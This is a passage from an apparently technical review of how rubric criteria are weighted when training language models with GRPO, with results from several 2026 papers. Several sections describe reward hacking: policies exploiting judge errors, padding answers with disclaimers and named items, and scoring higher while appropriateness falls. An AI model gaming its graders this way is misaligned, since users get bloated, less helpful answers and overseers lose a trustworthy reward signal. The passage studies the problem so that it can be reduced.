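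They also trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. Mistral's score on the WritingBench test, averaged over three runs, rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with continuous scores, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipped scores. The gain from clipping is much larger than the variation between runs. However, they did not train with yes-or-no verdicts, which are already bounded, or compare sets of weights in these experiments.

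### Dropping criteria that the judge scores inconsistently

Measuring a gain requires true labels. The method in *RAR²* instead relies on how consistently the judge grades the same response. The judge grades each response on each criterion K times, and the reliability of the averaged verdict is

ρ = V_between / (V_between + V_within / K)

V_between is the variance, across responses, of the judge's probability of passing them. V_within is the average variance of repeated verdicts on one response.

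Suppose that in five gradings on criterion C, Z passes four times and X and Y pass twice each. The average verdicts are 0.8 for Z and 0.4 for X and Y, and the variance of these averages is 0.053. The repeated verdicts on each of X, Y and Z have an average variance of 0.267, and dividing that by five also gives 0.053. The judge's inconsistency could account for the entire spread, including Z's higher average, so the estimated reliability is 0. If Z had passed five times and X and Y once each, the estimate would be about 0.88.

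Such estimates are imprecise for small groups, so the method fits a statistical model and computes the probability that the reliability is at least one half. If this probability is below 0.55, the method drops the criterion for all responses to that prompt. Otherwise the criterion keeps its original weight. The reward is the usual weighted sum over the remaining criteria, with average verdicts instead of single ones. The method always keeps criteria worth at least 8 points, positive or negative. This stops training from ignoring a vital safety check, but it also keeps the heaviest criteria in the reward even when the judge scores them erratically.

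*RAR²* reports GRPO training on medical, legal, financial and other professional questions, with 16 responses per prompt and five gradings. Averaged over five test sets, the score rose from 30.6% with the ordinary weighted sum to 33.7% for a 4-billion-parameter policy, and from 43.9% to 47.5% for a 30-billion-parameter one. The ordinary sum also averaged five verdicts, so the improvement comes from dropping criteria and not from the extra grading. Further runs with the smaller policy show that the choice of criteria to drop matters:

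| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| All criteria | 46.2% |
| Random criteria dropped, at the same rate | 43.1% |
| Unreliable criteria dropped, threshold 0.40 | 46.7% |
| Unreliable criteria dropped, threshold 0.55 | 49.7% |
| Unreliable criteria dropped, threshold 0.70 | 44.6% |

At a threshold of 0.40, the method drops only 1.6% of the criteria, and at 0.70 it drops 25.8%, including useful ones. The benefit depends on a fairly narrow range of thresholds. These scores come from the same held-out questions as the main results, so they may overstate how well the chosen threshold works.

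The best evidence comes from experts who compared responses without knowing which policy produced them. They preferred the policy trained with this method on 72 of 100 medical questions and the ordinary policy on 9. On legal and financial questions, the count was 79 to 18.

The paper also reports that the method's decisions agree with experts more than 95% of the time, but that figure is hard to interpret. For one judge, wrong verdicts fell from 27.8% of the sampled items to 1.8%, although the method dropped only 15% of the items. Dropping items cannot correct the verdicts on the rest, so the verdicts or the experts' labels must have differed between the two measurements.

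How much the method can help depends on how consistent the judge is. In the HealthBench runs, more than 40% of the criteria were unstable, meaning the judge gave conflicting verdicts on more than about a quarter of the responses. Other studies found far less inconsistency. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same verdict five times in a row on 99.2% of items about software code. Repeated verdicts in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) agreed 98.3% of the time. With judges that consistent, the method would have little inconsistency to remove.

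*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Shahriari, Som and Song, 2026) replaces the assigned points rather than keeping or dropping criteria. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, gives each exam question a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. In the paper, a network predicts both values for each criterion from its text and the prompt. If the judge marks every criterion, the model ranks responses by the sum of their verdicts, weighted by discrimination in place of the assigned points. On hard medical and scientific criteria, the method scored 2.8 to 5.6 points higher than ordinary GRPO. However, the model assumes that all the criteria reflect a single underlying quality, which doesn't suit responses like X and Z that are good in different ways.

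### Consistent mistakes

A judge can also be consistently wrong. In the *RAR²* experiments, making the judge always choose its most probable next token made its verdicts more stable but lowered its agreement with experts by more than 15%. If the judge always mistakes the line 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 for a statement of the formula, criterion A will look perfectly reliable and keep its full weight.

Such mistakes are often the most harmful. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards. They found that random errors mostly slow learning, but errors that a policy can learn to trigger can stall training or ruin the policy. Rubric judges mostly err by passing responses that should fail, which gives a policy something to exploit. In one study they cite, a weak judge graded medical responses during training, and the share of newly credited criteria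 that the responses did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A gain measured before training can therefore overstate a criterion's influence later, as the policy learns which responses the judge wrongly accepts.

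## How pass rates change a weight's influence during training

Even with a perfect judge, a criterion's influence depends on how many responses in the rollout group satisfy it. If all or none do, it has no influence. Because pass rates change as the policy learns, several training methods adjust the weights during training, but not all in the same direction.

### What spreads the rewards apart

GRPO learns from the differences between rewards in a group, so we can measure a criterion's influence by its share of the variance of those rewards. If a fraction p of the responses satisfy a criterion, its verdicts have a mean of p. The squared distance from that mean is (1 − p)² for a response that satisfies the criterion and p² for one that doesn't, which averages to p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 when half the responses satisfy the criterion, 0.06 when one of 16 does, and 0 when all or none do.

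A weight of w multiplies the variance by w². The variance of the total also depends on which criteria tend to occur together:

Var(R) = Σⱼ wⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σⱼ Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼwₖ Cov(cⱼ, cₖ)

The part that belongs to criterion j is

sⱼ = wⱼ² pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + Σₖ≠ⱼ wⱼwₖ Cov(cⱼ, cₖ)

and these parts add up to the whole variance.

If all 16 responses in a group satisfy a 10-point criterion and eight of them also satisfy a 2-point criterion, those eight earn a reward of 12 and the rest earn 10. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are +1 for the responses that satisfy the 2-point criterion and −1 for the others. The 2-point criterion therefore determines the whole update.

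The variance term also reduces the influence of rare successes. A 4-point criterion that one of 16 responses satisfies has a variance term of 16 × 0.059 = 0.94, slightly less than the 4 × 0.25 = 1 of a 2-point criterion that half of them satisfy. A low pass rate reduces a criterion's influence because few responses satisfy it, but each one that does still receives the full weight. If the criteria are uncorrelated, the average advantage of responses that satisfy criterion j is wⱼ/σ higher than that of the others, whatever the pass rate.

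Covariance can matter more than either the weight or the pass rate. In the group of X, Y and Z, every criterion except G has the same variance, 2/9, because either one or two of the three responses satisfy it. Their shares of the reward variance still differ widely:

| Weights | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −50% | −50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Rubric's points | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
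| Two-branch tree | 125% | 125% | 0% | −50% | −50% | −50% | 0% |

A negative share means that responses satisfying the criterion have below-average rewards. With equal weights, GRPO would therefore make the policy less likely to state the formula (A) or the dose (B), even though both have positive weights. With the rubric's own points, C accounts for all of the variance even though it has only 4 of the 22 positive points. Shares this extreme would be rare in a real group of 16 responses, but a criterion can have a negative share in a group of any size.

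### How many criteria can teach the policy anything

Tyagi and colleagues measured how often criteria are saturated or dead before training. They sampled responses from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct and Gemma 3 12B on 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and from their own dataset of questions about images. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were saturated and between 20% and 33% were dead, so only about half could affect the advantages.

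Criteria with higher weights were no more likely to be mixed than those with lower weights. On the image questions, 51% of criteria with weights of 1 to 3 were mixed, compared with 52% of those with a weight of 4 and 50% of those with higher weights. A criterion's weight was nearly uncorrelated with the variance of its verdicts. Within a typical category, 45% to 51% of the weight was on saturated or dead criteria.

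*RuACT* (2026) tracked 122,768 cases during GRPO training on RaR-Medicine, the source of the bicarbonate question, and found 35.7% saturated and 25.2% dead. The combined share stayed close to 60% throughout training. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% to 80% of criteria received the same verdict for every response, depending on the dataset and the policy. Both studies used groups of eight, which may partly explain why their figures are higher than those of other studies. A criterion with a true pass rate of 90% has a 43% chance of looking saturated in a group of eight, but only 19% in a group of 16.

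In a plain weighted sum, GRPO cancels the weight of a saturated or dead criterion, and moving that weight to the mixed criteria in proportion to their own weights would not change any advantage. Tyagi and colleagues call a criterion's share of its category's weight "training pressure", which overstates the harm by suggesting that half of the training effort is wasted.

A saturated criterion's weight matters in a category-balanced reward, which gives every category an equal share. If the criterion has 4 of its category's 5 points, only a fifth of that category's share can differ between responses. The other categories then have more influence than their equal shares would give them.

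### Adjusting weights by contrast

The method that Tyagi and colleagues propose, POW3R, starts from the category-balanced reward and gives every criterion a factor that multiplies its human weight. All factors start at 1. After each pass through the training prompts, POW3R updates them as follows:

1. It computes the variance v of the verdicts on each criterion. If fewer than three quarters of the verdicts are valid, the old factor stays.
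2. It measures the criterion's contrast as √(v + 0.0001), which is almost exactly the standard deviation.
3. It divides the contrast by the weighted average contrast of the category.
4. It averages the result with 1, which halves the distance from the original weight.
5. It clips the result to between 0.67 and 1.5.
6. It moves the old factor a fifth of the way towards the new value.

The reward then uses the adjusted weights, again dividing by their total within each category so that no category gains or loses weight overall.

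Take the explanation branch of the bicarbonate tree as a category, with the rubric's points as weights. Suppose that the pass rates in a group of 16 stay the same until the factors settle:

| Criterion | Points | Responses satisfying it | Contrast | Settled factor | Adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 8 | 0.50 | 1.47 | 5.87 |
| D | 3 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 2.01 |
| E | 2 | 16 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 1.34 |
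| F | 3 | 12 | 0.43 | 1.34 | 4.01 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The ratio of C's weight to F's hardly changes, rising from 1.33 to 1.46. The balance between items in different categories changes more. C and F together go from 54% to 71% of the explanation category's weight, which raises C's share of the whole reward from 15% to 21%. The formula and the dose, in the decision category, keep 25% each if their pass rates are equal.

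These changes are gradual. After three passes, each factor has moved only about half of the way to its settled value.

### Results on six policies

Tyagi and colleagues trained three policies on their image questions and three on English HealthBench conversations. They trained each policy using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt and averaged the results over three runs. The binary reward is 1 if a response satisfies every required criterion (on HealthBench, if it gets a perfect score) and 0 otherwise. The static reward is the usual weighted sum.

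The first number in each cell is the average rubric score, and the second is the percentage of prompts on which the response satisfied every required criterion.

| Policy | Before training | Binary | Static | Category-balanced | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Image questions* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 / 14.7 | 42.8 / 14.6 | 47.1 / 17.9 | 47.9 / 18.7 | 48.8 / 20.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 / 18.4 | 47.0 / 18.3 | 49.5 / 20.7 | 50.4 / 21.6 | 51.6 / 22.6 |
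| Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 / 7.7 | 33.9 / 7.6 | 35.8 / 8.5 | 36.7 / 9.4 | 37.8 / 10.3 |
| *HealthBench* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 / 4.2 | 27.8 / 4.0 | 29.6 / 3.8 | 30.5 / 4.6 | 32.7 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 / 4.4 | 27.9 / 4.4 | 29.9 / 4.5 | 30.7 / 4.8 | 31.5 / 4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 / 2.4 | 24.2 / 2.2 | 25.4 / 2.8 | 27.1 / 2.6 | 28.1 / 2.7 |

The policies learned almost nothing from the binary reward, probably because most groups contained no response that met every requirement. POW3R had the highest rubric score for all six policies, on average 2.2 points above the static reward. Balancing the categories accounts for 1.0 of those points and adapting the weights for the other 1.2.

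POW3R trailed the best reward in six comparisons, each time by 0.1 or 0.2 points, which is too little to count against the method. On HealthBench, two of the three policies met all the required criteria more often when trained with another reward. The other four losses were among 18 comparisons of the image policies on six outside tests.

POW3R also trained faster. With Qwen3-VL-4B, it reached a validation score of 48 by step 166, while static and category-balanced rewards both needed 581 steps. Tyagi and colleagues report a speed-up of 2.5 to 4 times, but this is a rough estimate because they checked the score only every 83 steps.

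Later comparisons by other groups found smaller gains. *RuACT* tested a reweighting method modeled on POW3R against ordinary GRPO on four medical and scientific benchmarks. The average score rose from 45.0 to 45.3 for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy and from 56.5 to 57.3 for a 4-billion-parameter one. Both medical scores fell for the smaller policy. Yazdani and colleagues found an average gain of 0.9 points over GRPO across four datasets with Qwen3.5-4B, but they ran each method only once.

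### Standardizing each criterion before weighting

*GDPO* standardizes each reward separately within the group instead of standardizing their total. It then multiplies the results by the weights, adds them up, and rescales the resulting advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

For a rubric, each mixed criterion would then have a variance of 1 before weighting, whatever its pass rate. Dawes also assumed standardized variables when he argued for equal weights. Satisfying a criterion changes a response's score by w/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2w if half the responses satisfy it and about 4.1w if only one of 16 does. Compared with a weighted sum, this increases the reward for rare successes but also the penalty for rare failures. If 15 of 16 responses satisfy a minor style criterion, the one that fails it loses about 4.1w, even if the judge made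 a mistake.

In the bicarbonate group, GDPO would rank X, Y and Z in the same order as a weighted sum with the same weights. All the mixed criteria there have the same variance, so standardizing them multiplies every verdict by the same number.

GDPO's experiments combined only two or three rewards, such as correctness and format, so they don't show how well the method works with a full rubric. On a competition math test, GDPO improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3% for one small model and up to 2.3% for another.

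*GDPO* also finds, more generally, that weights may fail to set priorities when one objective is much easier than another. Training then often improves the easy objective whatever the weights, and even a large weight on the hard one may not be enough to prioritize it. The paper recommends making the easy reward conditional on the hard one, for example by rewarding a short answer only if it is correct. Policies trained this way did better on the prioritized objective than policies trained with a larger weight on it.

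### Favoring criteria with room to improve

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, raise the weights of criteria on which the policy still scores poorly. Their judge scores responses on each criterion from 0 to 10. For each criterion, the method computes an average score, in which better responses count for more, and rescales it to a saturation P between 0 and 1. The new weight is proportional to

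w × (1 − P + ε)²

where ε is a small constant. The method then rescales the weights to keep their total unchanged.

Squaring makes this adjustment much stronger than POW3R's. If a 10-point criterion has a saturation of 0.9 and a 2-point criterion has a saturation of 0.5, their adjusted weights are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.5, so the 2-point criterion counts five times as much.

The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, including HealthBench and Arena-Hard. GPT-4o supplied the importance weights.

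| Policy | Equal weights | GPT-4o's weights | Focal Reward from equal weights | Focal Reward from GPT-4o's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 43.5 | 43.3 | 45.7 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 65.5 | 66.4 | 67.9 | 68.9 |

Adapting the weights helped more than choosing better starting weights. Replacing equal weights with GPT-4o's changed the average by between −0.2 and +0.9 points, while the adaptive versions beat their own starting weights by 1.3 to 2.5 points. The adaptive version scored higher in 35 of the 36 comparisons on single benchmarks. The comparison between GPT-4o's weights and equal weights is one of the few direct tests of a language model's importance weights in training, and it showed only a small benefit.

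The adaptive methods can favor different criteria. Suppose one of 16 responses gives the dose (B, 5 points), half show the calculation steps (D, 3 points), and 15 remark on the severity (E, 2 points). The table shows how much satisfying B or E is worth relative to D. The POW3R figures assume settled factors and a category containing only the two criteria being compared. The Focal Reward figures use the plain pass rate as the saturation. DIVA, a competing method, ignores the human weights and weights each criterion by its variance.

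| Method | B relative to D | E relative to D |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed points | 1.67 | 0.67 |
| POW3R | 1.15 | 0.48 |
| DIVA | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| GDPO | 3.44 | 1.38 |
| Focal Reward | 5.86 | 0.01 |

POW3R lowers the weight of the dose item relative to the calculation steps, while GDPO and Focal Reward raise it. Almost every response already makes the remark about severity. GDPO doubles that item's relative weight, while Focal Reward reduces it almost to zero. POW3R's success is therefore not evidence for adaptive weights in general, and a developer has to decide what the weights should adapt to.

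### Replacing points with difficulty and discrimination

In Rubric Response Theory (RRT), the item response method of Yazdani and colleagues, each response has a single hidden quality z. The chance that a response satisfies criterion j is

P(cⱼ = 1) = Φ(aⱼ(z − bⱼ))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, bⱼ is the criterion's difficulty and aⱼ is its discrimination. A response with quality bⱼ has an even chance of satisfying the criterion. RRT assumes that quality follows a standard normal distribution and uses the most probable z, given all the verdicts, as the reward. After each training step, it updates the network that predicts aⱼ and bⱼ from the text of the criterion.

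With the normal curve Φ, the ranking depends partly on the difficulty of the criteria, whereas with a logistic curve it would depend only on the total discrimination of the criteria that a response satisfies. Passing a hard criterion raises the estimate a lot, while failing it lowers the estimate only slightly, so two responses that satisfy the same number of criteria can receive different rewards.

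The bicarbonate question shows the drawback of assuming a single quality. If every criterion has a discrimination of 1, A and B have a difficulty of 1, C to F have a difficulty of 0, and G is left out, the estimated quality is −0.03 for X, 0.24 for Y and 0.63 for Z, the same order as with equal weights. Raising the difficulty of A and B to 3 lifts X above Y, but Z stays first. RRT treats X's failures on four easier criteria as evidence of low quality, and it cannot represent that a doctor needs the dose more than the explanation.

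With Qwen3.5-4B as the policy, RRT averaged 1.7 points above ordinary GRPO and 0.8 above POW3R across four datasets. Of two other policies, it scored 0.2 points below GRPO with one and 0.1 above with the other. Since each figure comes from one training run, RRT's advantage over POW3R could be due to chance.

RRT has two clearer side benefits. Policies trained with RRT wrote shorter responses than those trained with GRPO in all 12 combinations of policy and dataset. With Qwen3.5-2B, for example, the typical length grew by 22% during training, compared with 134% under GRPO. RRT can also select which criteria to judge, favoring those with high discrimination and a difficulty close to the quality of the current responses. Judging only half the criteria this way kept the average score within 0.1 points of GRPO with the full rubric.

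### Learnable or important

One objection to adaptive weights is that they favor what the policy can learn now over what matters. In the example above, POW3R lowers the weight of the dose relative to the calculation steps when only one response in 16 gives a dose. Tyagi and colleagues reply that the human weights remain the evaluation target. POW3R also starts from the human weights when it computes its adjusted weights.

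The protection that the starting weights give depends on the limits of the adjustment. With factors between 0.67 and 1.5, a POW3R criterion can overtake another in its category only if its human weight is at least 45% of the other's, so a 3-point criterion can overtake a 5-point one but a 2-point criterion can't. *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) has a stricter rule. It raises the weights of groups of criteria that the policy often fails, but always keeps criteria of the same type in order of severity, so a "must-have" never falls below a "should-have".

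Focal Reward has no such limit. A 10-point safety criterion with a saturation of 0.95 would have only a twentieth of the weight of a 2-point criterion at 0.5. If the policy then began to break the safety rule, the first few violations would barely reduce its reward. The weight would recover only once violations were common enough to lower the criterion's average score.

Some evidence suggests that keeping the human weights helps. In Yazdani and colleagues' experiments, DIVA scored 73.1 on the rubrics' own points, below ordinary GRPO at 73.8 and POW3R at 74.7. POW3R's results on image questions are stronger evidence, because Tyagi and colleagues scored all the policies with the static weighted sum. The static reward trains directly for that score, but the policies trained with POW3R still scored higher. However, Tyagi and colleagues break down their scores by category rather than by weight,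 so the averages could hide losses on the most important criteria.

Judge errors are a more serious problem for POW3R, because it cannot distinguish real differences between responses from inconsistent verdicts. If every response satisfies a criterion but the judge randomly fails 20% of them, the contrast is 0.40, almost as high as the 0.50 of a criterion that half the responses actually satisfy. POW3R would raise the weight of a criterion whose verdicts vary only because of judge errors.

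Yazdani and colleagues tested this by flipping verdicts on 30% of the criteria and measuring how closely each method's advantages matched those from an equal-weight count of the correct verdicts. At the middle of three noise levels, the similarity averaged 39% for fixed points, 36% for POW3R and 30% for DIVA. Without added errors, POW3R and fixed points were within half a point of each other on every dataset, so their gap under noise comes from the errors. A version of RRT fitted to the flipped verdicts did best, at 46%, although a plain count did slightly better than RRT when the errors were spread evenly over all criteria. Combining POW3R with repeated grading, as in *RAR²*, might help by keeping inconsistent verdicts from counting as contrast.

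Changing the weights cannot help with a dead criterion, however important it is. *RuACT* shows that the policy can often satisfy such a criterion when the prompt includes it. Adding the text of a dead criterion to the prompt raised the share of responses that satisfied it from 1% to 91%. The method therefore uses the policy with the criterion in its prompt as a teacher, and trains the policy without the criterion to imitate the teacher's word choices. It does this only if a response written with the criterion in the prompt scores higher than all the ordinary ones.

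When a criterion is saturated, *RuACT* writes finer criteria that distinguish between the current responses and gives them half of the original criterion's weight. With the 4-billion-parameter policy, the full method averaged 59.1 on the four benchmarks, compared with 57.3 for reweighting.

Adapted weights may also be useful only for the stage of training that produced them. Fan and Yoon trained a fresh policy on the final rubric from a MetaRubric run, with its adapted weights and revised wording. The policy scored 9.0 on the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard set, compared with 13.0 for the original run and 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with a fixed rubric. Each result comes from a single run, and the wording changed along with the weights. Still, the low score is a reason to keep the original weights on file instead of replacing them with the final ones.

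## Which behaviors a weighted sum improves

Adapting the weights changes how much each criterion counts, but the policy still earns its reward by collecting points, and some points are much easier to collect than others. If pⱼ is the probability that a response satisfies criterion j, the expected reward is

E[R] = Σ wⱼpⱼ / Σ wⱼ

For a given weight, raising pⱼ by one percentage point adds the same reward whether the criterion requires clinical judgment or a stock sentence. Training therefore favors criteria whose weight is high relative to how hard they are to meet, and criteria that only require a mention are often very easy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives the example of a triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated. Both can earn the same reward, but the policy can already write the reminder.

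### Why response Z is easier to learn than response X

Suppose the policy mostly writes responses like Y. Half of its responses also explain why the first dose is partial (C, 4 points), but only 5% recommend the right dose (B, 5 points). As a simple model, let a separate adjustable number θⱼ control each pass rate, with pⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−θⱼ)). A training step moves θⱼ in proportion to wⱼpⱼ(1 − pⱼ), so the pass rate rises in proportion to

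wⱼ[pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)]²

The rate of improvement is 0.25 for C, the explanation, and 0.011 for B, the dose. The explanation therefore improves 22 times as fast, even though the dose is worth more points. To improve at the same rate, B would need to be worth about 111 points, and HealthBench's maximum is 10. These figures are only an illustration, because in a real policy the same parameters affect many criteria, but a large difference in difficulty can still easily matter more than a modest difference in weight.

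After enough of these steps, the policy writes responses like Z, which explains the partial dose without giving one. But in a sum, earning points for C doesn't reduce the points for B, so the incentive alone should slow progress on the dose rather than cause a decline. Responses get worse only if the added material displaces content that meets the hard criteria or damages something the rubric doesn't check.

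### Coverage and appropriateness

The main experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* showed such a decline. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps on medical prompts from RubricHub, a large collection of model-written rubrics with about 30 criteria per question. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not the training judge, then scored the policies on two sets of HealthBench criteria. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly.

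The table gives averages over three training runs, except for the untrained model.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness | Mean length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, heavier critical criteria | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, one appropriateness criterion added | 33.7 | 34.2 | 10,600 |
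| Groups that must all hold, original wording | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| One overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
| Groups that must all hold, rewritten | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |

With the ordinary weighted sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points while appropriateness fell by 28.1. Appropriateness fell similarly in an 8B model, from 62.5 to 29.5. In a repeat of the 4B runs, it dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

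One test prompt is "My baby has a fever." The trained policy's answer was 10,890 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which requires an emergency referral that isn't too verbose or indirect.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. Appropriateness fell by only 8.2 points, from 78.0 to 69.8, when scored by a model from the same family as the training judge, but by 19.3 points, from 33.7 to 14.4, when scored by GPT-5.6-luna. It fell under all three judges. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts match physicians' almost as well as the average physician's do (a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65), though it does worse on complex responses.

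Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter and left appropriateness about the same. The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause, but these answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. When a strong penalty for moving away from the original model kept answers to 4,100 characters, appropriateness stayed at 49.3, but coverage reached only 28.4, so the policy had learned little.

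Responses with high rubric scores can be good training examples. Supervised training on RubricHub's example responses, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. Those examples may come from a more capable source than a 4B policy, so this is not a clean comparison with reinforcement learning.

### Edits that raise the reward

The researchers also measured the incentive before training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how much the reward changed on a scale from 0 to 100.

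| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups that must all hold | One overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −1.7 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

A paraphrase changes the reward by about 1 point, so smaller differences mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming a concrete item adds 7.3 points, and a needless test loses none because no criterion forbids it. A policy could drop its key recommendation, name one more item, and still get a higher reward.

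Deleting the key recommendation barely lowers the score under the other two rewards either, so this edit is weaker evidence against sums than the researchers suggest. The rubric may not have a separate item for that recommendation, or the judge may still give credit based on the rest of the answer.

Fan and Yoon have evidence that judges do give such credit. They took 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything needed to satisfy it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of these criteria, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8%. In one case the rubric required the response to ask where the patient lived, and the judge gave credit for a remark that guidelines differ between regions. If a vague remark is enough, earning credit takes almost no effort, and a larger weight only increases the reward for the vague remark.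 Fan and Yoon therefore revise the wording of such criteria as well as their weights.

### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the experiment in other domains and, to compare them, measured appropriateness with the same four general criteria in each. A response should deal with the main request first, fit the user's situation, leave out unhelpful or repeated material, and separate supported claims from uncertain ones. The second and third columns below give the change in reward from edits before training, and the last gives the change in appropriateness after training with the weighted sum.

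| Domain | Naming an item | Adding unrequested substance | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 |

Medicine had the largest rewards for both edits and the largest loss. In science, naming an item left the reward unchanged on 195 of 300 answers, because the criteria require things like a derivation of a threshold energy. The science policy still became less focused, because it earned reward by adding correct, relevant material that nobody had asked for.

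The edits don't predict the whole pattern, however. Both edits earned more reward in dialogue than in science, but appropriateness fell less in dialogue. Adding substance earned nearly as much reward in writing as in medicine, but the writing responses improved. The researchers don't explain the writing result. One plausible reason is that a story or essay benefits more from extra material than an answer to a worried parent does. The rubrics also differ, with 7.5 criteria per question in science and 27 to 32 elsewhere, so the effects of subject and rubric are hard to separate.

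### Could heavier weights have worked?

Changing the weights to keep easy criteria from outweighing a critical one did not detectably improve appropriateness. The researchers left every criterion's wording unchanged, tripled the weight of criteria tagged as critical (13.5% of the total), set the weights of formatting criteria (7.2%) and duplicates (11.3%) to 0, and set the weight of criteria asking for needless tests (2.6%) to −1. Appropriateness was 25.3 with the new weights and 26.0 with the original ones, a difference well within the variation between runs.

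These weights were too mild to rule out heavier weighting of critical criteria as a remedy. A typical medical rubric of 30 criteria would have about four critical criteria and 20 ordinary ones. If all the original weights were equal, tripling the weight of the critical criteria would raise their share of the positive weight from 13.5% to about 38%. A response that failed one critical criterion could still offset the loss by meeting three ordinary ones. To prevent this, a critical criterion would have to weigh more than 20 times as much as an ordinary one.

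Weights that large might stop the policy from omitting a critical decision, but they probably wouldn't stop the padding. Once every response in a rollout group satisfies A and B, the weights on those two items cancel, however large they are, and GRPO keeps rewarding the extra explanation in C to F. Very large weights would also magnify the judge's errors on the critical criteria.

The same paper contains a better argument for heavy weights. In another run, the researchers added one fixed criterion to every rubric, which required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Its weight was the rubric's total weight divided by the number of groups (two to five), so it made up between 17% and 33% of the new total. Appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2 and coverage didn't get worse, even though the training judge applied the criterion poorly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro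 reviewed a sample of the judge's failing verdicts on the untrained model's answers and found 52% unwarranted.

Weighting a criterion heavily can improve a weighted sum if the criterion checks the right thing. But the gain is less impressive here because the added criterion requires nearly what the appropriateness test measures.

Combining the verdicts differently helped about as much, without new content. Appropriateness rose to 34.9 when the judge credited a group only if all its original criteria held, and to 36.7 with one overall score for the whole list. The simple model from the start of this section suggests why grouping helps only partly. If B and C form a group worth 9 points and pass independently, C improves about 2.8 times as fast as B instead of 22 times. Grouping narrows this gap almost entirely by slowing C, so B improves about as fast as before.

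None of these rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The group scores are still summed, so a policy can still gain reward by writing more. Among the reinforcement-learning runs without a penalty for moving away from the original model, the highest appropriateness score was 44.1, from a reward that used one overall score plus the added criterion.

### Missing criteria as the explanation

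Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they attribute it to what rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on RubricHub's medical questions with a strong training judge. Three other strong models then compared the trained and untrained models. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not. On a 1-to-7 scale, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85.

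Mahmoud and colleagues sorted the criteria by what the judge must check. About 90% of the weight is on criteria that reward a response for containing something, and only 8.6% is on criteria that depend on the response being correct or avoiding something. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should include, but can hardly list every way it might mislead or ramble. The table shows the share of each kind of criterion that responses satisfied, weighted by points.

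| Kind of criterion | Share of weight | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Something to avoid | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

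The largest gains were on disclaimers and topic mentions, which is what the incentive argument predicts. A policy can add a line about consulting a doctor to almost any answer. Specific statements have half the total weight, but they require knowledge and improved by only 12.6 points. (Their large share mostly reflects how many there are, so it doesn't mean that each has a high weight.)

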